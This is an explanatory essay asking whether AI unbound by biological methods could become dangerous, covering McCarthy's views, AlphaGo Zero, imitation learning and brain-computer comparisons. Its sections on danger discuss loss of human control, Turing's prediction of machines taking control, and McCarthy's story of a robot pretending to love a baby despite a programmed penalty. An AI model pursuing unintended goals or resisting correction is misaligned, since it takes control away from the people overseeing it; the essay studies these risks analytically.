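# Could AI that is not limited to biological methods become dangerous?

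## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) hoped that machines would one day think better than people do, and some mathematicians of the same generation worried about what would follow if they did. One form of this worry starts from the differences between brains and machines. Evolution gave people brains of a certain size, with slow signals and a small working memory, but engineers do not need to copy these features when they build a machine. Some people infer that there is no natural limit to how capable machines can become, and that machine intelligence could therefore become a serious threat.

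### McCarthy's definition

John McCarthy (1927–2011), the Stanford computer scientist whom many credit with naming the field of AI, made a well-known statement about its methods in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for laymen. He described AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Although this work is related to using computers to understand human intelligence, he wrote, AI "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable".

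He did not define "biologically observable" methods, but his other answers make the meaning fairly clear. He said that AI is sometimes, but not usually, about simulating human intelligence. Most researchers, he said, study the problems that the world presents to intelligence, and they can use methods that nobody has observed in people or that need far more computing than a person can do. Biologically observable methods, then, are ways of perceiving, learning and reasoning that can be found by studying people or animals. AI may use these methods and any others that work.

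McCarthy's standard example of the difference was chess. A good human player makes plans and considers only a few moves. Chess programs lacked such planning and made up for it by examining far more positions. McCarthy estimated that beating a world champion by brute force would take 200 million positions a second. He wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He therefore allowed non-biological methods but did not claim they were better.

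McCarthy's earlier writings also support reading his remark about biology as advice on research strategy. In *AI as CS and the scientific epistemology of the common sense world*, a message to an AI mailing list, McCarthy (1988) distinguished three ways to study intelligence: through the physiology of the brain, through psychology, and through the tasks that people face in achieving goals. AI, the approach he had chosen, was the study of the tasks. He expected all three to succeed eventually, with the first to succeed helping to complete the others. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he called the choice between simulating the human intellect and analysing the world's problems "more a race" than a decision, and in 2007 he added that both racers seemed to be walking.

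McCarthy also defines intelligence narrowly, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This leaves out everything else that ability requires, such as the army a general needs to carry out a brilliant plan. Power, the ability to change the world, depends on access, resources and other people's responses as well as on intelligence, so a machine could be highly intelligent in McCarthy's sense and still have little power.

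McCarthy wrote hopefully but briefly about how far machines might go. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, McCarthy (1978) gave the field's ultimate goal as understanding intelligence well enough "to make computers more intelligent than people", and added that researchers were far from it. In 2007 he named a more modest aim, programs that achieve goals as well as humans do. This is close to what people now call human-level AI, or AGI, a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people across nearly all of them. McCarthy answered "I think yes" to the question of whether an AI system could raise itself to higher and higher levels by thinking about AI, but added that AI had not yet reached the point where this process could begin. He gave no argument for his answer and no estimate of where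 the process would stop.

The definition contains no claim about how intelligent machines could become or whether they would be dangerous. It would still hold if the best possible machine were only slightly cleverer than a person, or if every such machine were harmless.

### What McCarthy wrote about danger

In the 2007 text, McCarthy answered a question about whether AI is a bad idea without mentioning danger. He listed the philosopher John Searle, who thought the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent; the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought AI impossible; the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought it immoral; and some disappointed investors. A reader who knew only this text might conclude that McCarthy never considered danger.

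The concern goes back to at least 1972. *Robots* (McCarthy, 1972) listed six problems that robotics had to solve, most of them technical, such as how to represent facts, predict the results of actions, and find the people in a television picture. The fifth was how to be sure that intelligent robots will "behave nicely, and won't get notions of conquering the world", whether for themselves or for people who might like to do that. McCarthy wrote that researchers had made a start on each problem but had solved none. The outline attached to the 1978 encyclopedia draft has an entry for "the problem for humanity" under AI's future, but the draft ends before reaching it.

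McCarthy later turned to design, asking in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) what a robot would need to know about its own mind. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces a section in which he argued that human-like emotions would not arise in a robot as a by-product of intelligence. Someone would have to build them in, and he thought no one should. He also argued that robots should not let a subgoal become independent of the larger goal that gave rise to it, as happens in the human mind. His example was a child's ideas of good and bad, which the child learns to please its parents.

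*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004), a short story, shows how a small numerical difference can decide what a robot does. In the story, the law forbids giving household robots desires of their own, and their designers have programmed in a strong penalty for passing as persons. A neglected baby will die unless somebody shows it affection, and its mother orders the robot to love it. The robot calculates from the values in its program that pretending to love the baby scores 0.002 higher than not pretending. It puts on a doll's face and a female voice, and the baby drinks. Investigators find that the robot did not malfunction but carried out its original program in circumstances its designers did not foresee. A change of 0.05 in one coefficient would have prevented what it did. The story also gives a rule for living with such machines, "Never ask an AI system what to do," and recommends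 asking instead what would follow from each possible action.

So McCarthy regarded harmful behaviour as an open but solvable design problem, and did not attribute it to the freedom to use non-biological methods. Other people had already connected machine intelligence with danger.

### Early warnings

The British mathematician Alan Turing raised this possibility in two talks around 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast, he considered keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would still feel humbled as a species. Turing gave some reason to expect machines to surpass people, but hardly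 any to expect that they would then want to be in charge.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how a machine could be dangerous without having ambitions of its own. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warns that a machine may carry out its task literally and too fast for people to interfere. People should therefore be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want, because they may discover a mistake only after the damage is done. This is an early description of misalignment, a system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend. The introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes another remark by Wiener, which places the danger in "what man makes of" the machine rather than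 in the machine itself. The two remarks are broadly consistent, since both trace the danger to what people ask for.

Wiener's evidence that machines can surpass their makers was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to beat Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* the same year that a machine has no will and that its output follows from what people put into it. McCarthy's account of the program in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971) is useful to both sides, because the program could outplay its author but was still limited by its method. McCarthy reports that it drew some games with the American champion until he learned how it played. Yet it repeatedly lost to one trick, in which a single king pins down two enemy men while the rest of the board plays out. The loss lay too far ahead for the program's search to find, and nobody could add the missing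 knowledge because no setting of its adjustable numbers corresponded to it.

The best-known statement of the claim came from the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965, five years after Wiener's. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* credits him with first describing what might happen when machines begin to increase their own intelligence.

### Networks, training and language models

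Samuel's program scored a position using a formula containing a few numbers, such as the relative worth of a king and an ordinary man. To improve the formula, Samuel had the program go through published games between masters and adjust the numbers so that its choices matched the masters' moves as often as possible. The AI systems that the argument now concerns are trained in a similar way, on a vastly larger scale.

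A *neural network* is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers that each pass their outputs to the next. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by an adjustable number called a *weight*, adds up the results plus one more adjustable number, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The name comes from the units' loose likeness to nerve cells.

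*Training* is the procedure that sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples a very large number of times.

A *language model* is a network (today nearly always a very large one) that has learned in this way to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To write, the computer picks a likely one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. When they connect the model to software that acts on its output, by running programs or sending messages, they call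 the result an *agent*.

One of McCarthy's assumptions does not hold for machines built this way. In 2007 he wrote that the abilities of programs correspond to mechanisms that designers understand well enough to put in. He also judged that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. The developer of a language model understands the training procedure, but nobody writes the mechanisms that the weights carry out, and the model acquires much of its ability from text. Developers can therefore produce abilities they do not understand, which affects how fast machines may improve and how well their makers can foresee what they will do.

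### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the inference from method to danger needs six premises:

1. AI need not copy biology.
2. Limits peculiar to brains therefore do not bind it.
3. The limits that remain lie far above human level.
4. Engineers can get a good part of the way there.
5. The resulting systems might act harmfully, in pursuit of their own goals or their users'.
6. They would have the power to do serious harm.

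McCarthy's definition supplies only the first premise. The second follows from the first if it means only that a machine need not run at the speed of nerve cells or fit inside a skull. The other premises are claims about the world that need separate support. For the third, Scientific American argues that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person. The argument requires more than this, because the lack of a known barrier just above the most intelligent person does not show that AI could go far beyond that level. The philosopher David Chalmers has given a more careful argument for this step.

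Because the premises form a chain, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the last four premises a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it, ends with about 0.66 for all four together. With 0.5 for each, the result is about 0.06. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how people who disagree moderately about each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion. Refuting the third premise would defeat this argument but would not rule out other arguments that AI could be dangerous. Even if machines could never get far beyond human level, a human-level system in the wrong hands, or in a great many copies, might still do serious harm.

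The commonest mistake comes early, in a slide from "not bound by biological limits" to "not bound by any limits". A little notation helps here. Let B be the set of methods found in people and animals, and let M be the set of methods that a machine could run. McCarthy held that computers can simulate any kind of machine, and if brains count as machines, then M contains everything in B and more besides. It follows that, cost and speed aside, the best result obtainable with M is at least as good as the best obtainable with B:

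best(M) ≥ best(B)

We cannot tell from the inequality how large the difference is, and it does not imply that best(M) is infinite. For some tasks the difference is zero. For example, neither a person nor a computer can do better than draw at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent, because the game itself limits the best possible result.

McCarthy gave a less trivial example in which the problem also dictates the method. Suppose a chess program has found a move that wins a pawn, then sees that one reply to another move would win the opponent a rook. It can reject that second move without examining the opponent's other replies. This shortcut, the alpha-beta heuristic, can cut a search of 100,000,000 positions to about 10,000 if the program looks at the best moves first. McCarthy noticed it in 1956 and concluded that every human player already used it, including the programmers whose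 programs did not. McCarthy wrote that good play requires the shortcut or something equivalent, "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian". Where a problem dictates the method in this way, an AI that is free to depart from biology gains no better method, though it may still be much faster.

### What would count as danger

AI can lead to harm in at least three ways, which draw on different parts of the argument. *Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. This requires only a capable enough system and a willing user, so the system needs no goals of its own. McCarthy's robots that conquer the world on behalf of "people that might like to do that" are an example.

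An *accident* is harm that nobody intends, caused by a system that fails or that people rely on in conditions it doesn't suit. The system need not be very intelligent. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than practising doctors did, provided its users observed its limitations. McCarthy pointed out that it had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals or death. A hospital that let such a program treat people unsupervised could have killed some of them.

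*Loss of human control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system that is acting against their interests. Turing predicted this. It is the hardest danger to argue for, because the system must have goals that conflict with people's and enough power to prevail when they resist. It can overlap with accidents and misuse. An accident of the kind Wiener described becomes loss of control if the machine's makers cannot switch it off, and a criminal may release a system that he cannot stop.

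Serious harm here means harm on the scale of a major disaster or a war: deaths in the thousands or more, or the long failure of services on which a whole country depends. A lower threshold would make the claim too easy to support, because ordinary software already causes financial losses and occasional deaths, which can be explained without premises about superintelligence. The most extreme harms are human extinction and the permanent loss of people's ability to decide their own future. These are far beyond the threshold, and it would take much more than evidence that AI could help cause a disaster to show that it could permanently end human control.

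## How machine methods differ from those of brains

People who defend the first premise, that AI need not copy biology, often compare AI with flight. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, yet they fly much faster than any bird. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Wilbur Wright, however, got the idea of balancing an aeroplane by twisting its wing tips partly from watching buzzards. An aeroplane's wing also holds it up in the same way as a gliding bird's, because the same physical laws apply to both. A machine can therefore resemble an animal because engineers copied the animal, or merely because both face the same problem.

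The analogy with aeroplanes also leaves out where a system's knowledge comes from. Developers train language models on human writing, whereas engineers don't build aeroplanes from records of birds in flight. A system could therefore have entirely non-biological machinery and still depend on people for what it knows.

### Search in place of understanding

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of a program that wins by methods no person could use. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as two. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, reports that it reached nearly 200 million positions a second when the position was quiet but averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could examine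 every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and it followed selected lines further.

McCarthy complained that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding". He had hoped that chess would serve AI as the fruit fly served genetics, but he thought the desire to win had spoiled it for that purpose, as if geneticists had started breeding flies for racing.

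Deep Blue contained more human understanding than this complaint suggests. Like Samuel's checkers program, it scored positions with a formula, but its formula had about 8,000 features, including king safety and pawn arrangement. According to slides from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, the aim was to build in every scoring term found in chess books, and the chip's speed was secondary. After the 1996 version lost to Kasparov 4–2, Campbell and colleagues decided its search was already good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring formula. They added features to fix problems they saw in the Kasparov games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 1997 result how much each change contributed.

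McCarthy considered Go a harder test. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. He wrote that people do this in chess too, but that chess programs treat the board as a whole and compensate with far more computation. Go programs were still very bad players in 2007, despite considerable effort. He called this a "scandalous weakness" and expected researchers to overcome it sooner or later. They did so within nine years, but without programming in the mechanism he described.

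### Learning Go without human games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The early versions of AlphaGo, as DeepMind (2017) explains, began by training on thousands of games between human players. AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules and had it play against itself in a repeating loop:

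1. A neural network with random weights looks at a board position. It outputs a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. Whenever a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program uses the score to update its averages for the moves that led there.
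3. The program plays one of the moves that the search visited most, then does the same for the other side. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training changes the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

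Step 4 reduces a quantity called the *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term measures how wrong the estimate was. The second term becomes smaller as the network's move probabilities, p, approach those from the search, π. The third is a small penalty on large values of the network's weights, θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

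The loop works because the network plays better with a search than without one, so it can always learn from the stronger play that search produces. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A network similar to AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict the moves of human experts, predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

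The program found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored new variations. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the approach to chess, where the best programs still relied on scoring formulas that experts had refined by hand for decades. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat the leading chess program.

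AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, so it examined about 4,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's number. These rates don't fairly compare the total computing each program used, because the games differ and each use of AlphaGo Zero's network takes far more arithmetic than scoring a position did in Deep Blue. But the lower rate fits McCarthy's view that a program with more understanding can search less, although AlphaGo Zero's understanding came from training rather than from a programmer.

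These results are strong evidence for the first premise, but only for certain kinds of problems. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, could easily play millions of games, and always received the correct result. Doctors and generals have none of these advantages, and a machine doing their work would not have them either.

### Backpropagation and the brain

To train a network, a computer must calculate whether to raise or lower each weight, and by how much. A large language model has many billions of weights, so testing them one at a time would take far too long. *Backpropagation*, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, calculates the changes for all the weights in a single backward pass through the network.

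A network with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose that it multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. If the input is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. Let the right answer be 5, and let the error be the square of the difference. The computer works backwards from the output:

- The output is 1 too high, so the error grows at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2 as the output rises.
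- The output grows at a rate of 2 (the value of w₁) as w₂ rises, so the error grows at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4.
- The output grows at a rate of 3 (the value of w₂) as w₁ rises, so the error grows at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6.

The computer lowers each weight by a small fraction of its rate. If the fraction is one hundredth, w₂ becomes 2.96, w₁ becomes 1.94 and the output falls to about 5.74. More rounds would bring the output close to 5.

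The correction to w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a later connection. A computer can look this value up, but a nerve cell has no obvious way to detect the strength of connections further along. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that backpropagation would also need information to travel rapidly backwards along nerve fibres, which carry their signals forwards.

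Later work has weakened these objections without removing them. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if the backward pass uses fixed random numbers instead of the true weights, because the forward weights gradually adjust to suit them. This method works on small problems but has done much worse than backpropagation on difficult image recognition. In a 2020 review, Lillicrap, Hinton and others proposed that the brain's many feedback connections might change the activity of earlier cells, and that these changes could serve as an error signal. Nobody has yet shown that brains learn like this. Hinton said in 2023 that he had come to suspect that backpropagation is a better learning method than the one the brain uses.

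The first premise holds whether or not brains approximate backpropagation. If they do, modern AI is closer to biology than it looks, but engineers adopted the method because it worked, without waiting for evidence that animals use it.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in AlphaGo Zero), argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power, especially search and learning, have in the long run beaten methods that build in researchers' ideas about how people think. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers who built in human knowledge made quick gains and then stalled, and others overtook them with simpler methods and more computing power. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like their programs to use their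 own understanding.

If Sutton is right, AI usually does better when it departs from human methods. His evidence is historical, though, and comes from fields with plentiful data or an easy way to tell success from failure.

An objection is that computing power achieves little without good *priors*, or assumptions that favour some answers before any evidence comes in. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that in theory a sufficiently open-ended search would keep improving with more computing. In practice, they argue, blind search would need far too much computing to produce anything good, and even strong chess engines examine only a small part of the possibilities. Priors make the search practical, but they also rule out or disfavour some answers, so a system may reach a limit that no amount of extra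 computing can overcome.

AlphaGo Zero shows how much design can matter. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, a better arrangement of layers added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Sutton could fairly reply that neither change put any knowledge of Go into the program. If his position allows general priors like these, it is not far from the view that design matters. The two views still differ on where more specific priors should come from, and language models get most of theirs from human text.

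### Does imitation keep language models near human level?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a network that learns to predict what people write can do better than those people. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained networks to predict the next symbol in the written record of a game. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers did not give the networks the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. They then had each network play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

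The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting at which the program almost always picks the move it gives the highest probability, instead of picking moves in proportion to their probabilities.

To see why this helps, suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator would also find the best move 40% of the time, but if it always chose the most likely move, it would find the best one every time. Low temperature works like a vote in which the most common move wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting, an imitator can never beat the best contributor without lowering the temperature. In the actual chess games,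 most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions.

The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' games were indeed less varied. A vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share, or find a move that none of them would consider. The researchers warn that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

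A model trained by imitation can surpass individuals in other ways too. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on what simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and was wrong at random about the rest, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. A model can also do well when experts share misconceptions, provided they write mostly about what they know. Finally, a model may combine facts that no single expert knew all of, as a cryptographer and a lawyer might when they work on the same case. So imitation can take a model beyond the level of any one person, and its limit, if there is one, would be closer to what can be assembled from everything people have written.

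Developers have also stopped relying on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's loop, except that the model starts with what it has learned from people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training, with no human examples of reasoning, raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. Genewein and colleagues write that in the past year the training stages that follow text prediction, often including reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing as text prediction itself, and then more.

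Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that the original models, when allowed hundreds of attempts, solved at least as many problems as the trained ones, which suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A group at Nvidia replied the same year that longer training produced solutions the original model never found. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards. Genewein and colleagues list more recent products of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. If these results hold up, learning from human text seems very unlikely to keep a system near the level of an ordinary person.

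### The abstraction barrier

Machines might solve problems people cannot and still be unable to invent the concepts needed to state new problems and answers. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the *abstraction barrier* and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He thinks computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because this takes an agent with experience to connect symbols to the physical world. Language models were given concepts such as force, which people had extracted from the world over centuries. If he is right, the models' rapid gains on tests show how well they have mastered human concepts and give little reason to expect equally fast progress beyond them.

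The report illustrates the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. According to the report, the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, also from Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as an example too. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for proposing new explanations when little data suggests them.

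The thought experiment is less decisive than it seems, because no single person before Newton could have reached general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries of instruments, observations and mathematics, so a fair test would let the model run experiments and build on its results. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences in Go also suggest that a system can find useful patterns that no human supplied, though only within rules that people had written down.

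Researchers have begun to build models that could allow a test like this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models trained only on old text, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest has 13 billion weights, far fewer than a leading modern system, and each model predicts text from after its cutoff less well than earlier text. The developer of one model with a 1900 cutoff also gave it reinforcement training on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model's page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a physics score of 0.58. Because the training rewarded the model for reasoning about these contradictions, the score is weak evidence of whether it could have noticed them unaided. For now, the abstraction barrier is a reasonable hypothesis that has not been tested directly.

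Genewein and colleagues also don't treat the barrier as final. They suggest that large groups of human-level systems might together go far beyond human level even if no single system could pass the barrier, and that systems which learn by interacting with the world might overcome it. Learning this way would take time, because although a machine may propose a new law of nature quickly, it must still wait for chemical reactions and experiments to confirm the law.

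### Do networks and brains converge?

Systems that learn by different methods may still arrive at similar results. Researchers test this by comparing *representations*, the patterns of activity that encode an input in a network or a brain. They show the same pictures to both and check whether pictures that produce similar patterns in one also do so in the other.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They proposed that the networks are all approaching a common model of reality. In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many vision networks with brain scans and found that the features that different networks share are also the ones that best match the human brain. Networks and brains seem to be similar here because they solve the same problem,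 as do the wings of birds and aeroplanes.

Part of the resemblance may, however, come from the training data, which people choose. Also in 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of one vision network on different kinds of pictures. The versions most similar to the brain were the largest ones trained on scenes that people see, rather than on satellite images or pictures of cells. Whatever the cause, similar representations do not imply similar limits, just as aeroplanes fly much faster than birds even though their wings have a good deal in common.

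### How far today's systems are free of biology

The answer differs between a system's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), its way of learning and the content it learns from.

| System | Architecture | Learning | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess chips and tree search | Very little; people chose the features it scored | Human chess knowledge |
| AlphaGo Zero | Neural network and tree search | Backpropagation on games against itself | The rules of Go |
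| Language models | Very large neural network | Backpropagation on text, then on ratings and checkable tasks | Mostly human writing |

The architecture of neural networks owes something to biology, but less than their name suggests. The kind of layer that AlphaGo Zero used to process the board goes back to a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who took the idea from studies of vision in cats. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, came from engineers working on translation. It compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, which no known circuit in the brain does. The way these networks learn is even further from anything biologists have observed. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas a person keeps learning throughout life.

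The most general systems in the table still learned most of what they know from people, and the only ones that owe almost nothing to human knowledge play board games. Reinforcement learning reduces this dependence in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It does much less in subjects where checking an answer requires human judgment or slow experiments.

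## Whether human intelligence is an upper limit

A language model gets most of its knowledge from people, but it runs on very different hardware from a human brain. The second premise of the argument is that limits specific to brains do not apply to machines. The third premise is that the remaining limits lie far above human level. This premise is false if any of those limits stops machines at human level or only slightly above it.

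### Brains and computers compared

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's birth canal, which limits the size of the brain. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about advanced AI, describes the human level of intelligence as an accident of this constraint and of others, such as the slow firing of nerve cells. The brain must also run on about 20 watts, already around a fifth of the energy that a resting body uses, and each person has only one lifetime in which to learn. Common estimates for brains and computers differ enormously:

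| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.4 kg | From a single chip to a group of large buildings |
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022; around a billion watts for the largest data centres |
| Rate of operation | A nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | About 75 metres a second in a fast nerve fibre | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
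| Words learned from | Perhaps 100 million by the early teens | About 11 trillion for Llama 3, a language model from 2024 |

The difference in signal speed matters most for how large a machine can be. At 75 metres a second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In optical fibre, a signal crosses a 500-metre building in 2.5 microseconds, 1/800 of that time, although switches along the way add some delay. A machine can therefore fill a large building and still send messages from one end to the other in less time than a brain takes to send them from one side to the other.

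Slow cells also limit how many steps a brain can take in sequence. A nerve cell needs a few thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, so in the half-second it takes to recognise a face, a signal can pass through only about a hundred cells one after another. The brain makes up for this by using many of its 86 billion cells at once. A processor completes a billion cycles in the same half-second, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that a machine can combine long sequences of steps with parallel work.

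But these ratios are a poor guide to how much faster a machine will do a person's work. A processor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a busy nerve cell, which fires about 200 times a second. A language model might write 100 word fragments a second, or about 75 words, while a person speaks about 2.5 words a second. The model is only about thirty times faster than the person because it needs billions of arithmetic operations to produce each fragment.

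Brains also use much less energy. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. One H100 chip performs roughly that many simple operations a second, but uses 35 times the brain's power. A billion watts could run at most 1.4 million of these chips in a data centre, or 50 million brains. But engineers can keep adding chips, whereas nobody can enlarge a brain. A chip that matched the brain's arithmetic would still need the right program to be intelligent.

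A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to get through Llama 3's training text (last row of the table). A machine can therefore take in far more than a lifetime's reading. It also seems to need that much, whereas a child learns to talk from about a hundred-thousandth as many words.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) makes a more basic objection to arguments from speed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an early Intel processor was too slow to recognise live speech while faster ones can do it. The processor example only partly supports Yampolskiy, because the early processor,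 given enough memory and a suitable program, would eventually have reached the right words. Speed only made the answer arrive in time, whereas a dog has no slow method of playing chess to speed up. Speed can still help create new abilities, because faster computers let developers train bigger networks on more data. Walsh himself credits most of the advances in speech recognition and computer vision to this.

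### Copies that share what they learn

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Three are differences of degree. Digital systems can take in and produce information faster, process it faster, and hold far more in memory. The other three exist because a program is separate from the machine that runs it. A system can move to a better computer, make exact copies of itself that include everything it has learned, and share its experience with those copies. When a human expert dies, most of what she knew is lost, and training a successor takes decades.

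Geoffrey Hinton made this sharing central to his warnings about AI in 2023. Developers already use it when they train a network:

1. They put identical copies of the network on many computers and give each copy different data.
2. Each copy calculates how its weights should change in response to its own data.
3. The computers average these changes and apply the average to every copy.

Copies of a neural network can all learn from data that only one of them saw, and still remain identical. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be useless in another. They have to explain what they know in words, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits. Copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits at a time.

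Counting bits exaggerates the advantage, however. A trillion tiny changes to weights may contain little new knowledge, whereas a short message like "the bridge is closed" is very useful to a driver who knows the road. The method also works only while the copies are learning, and the copies customers use normally have fixed weights. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide, because it shows what happened after each choice but not what would have happened after a different one.

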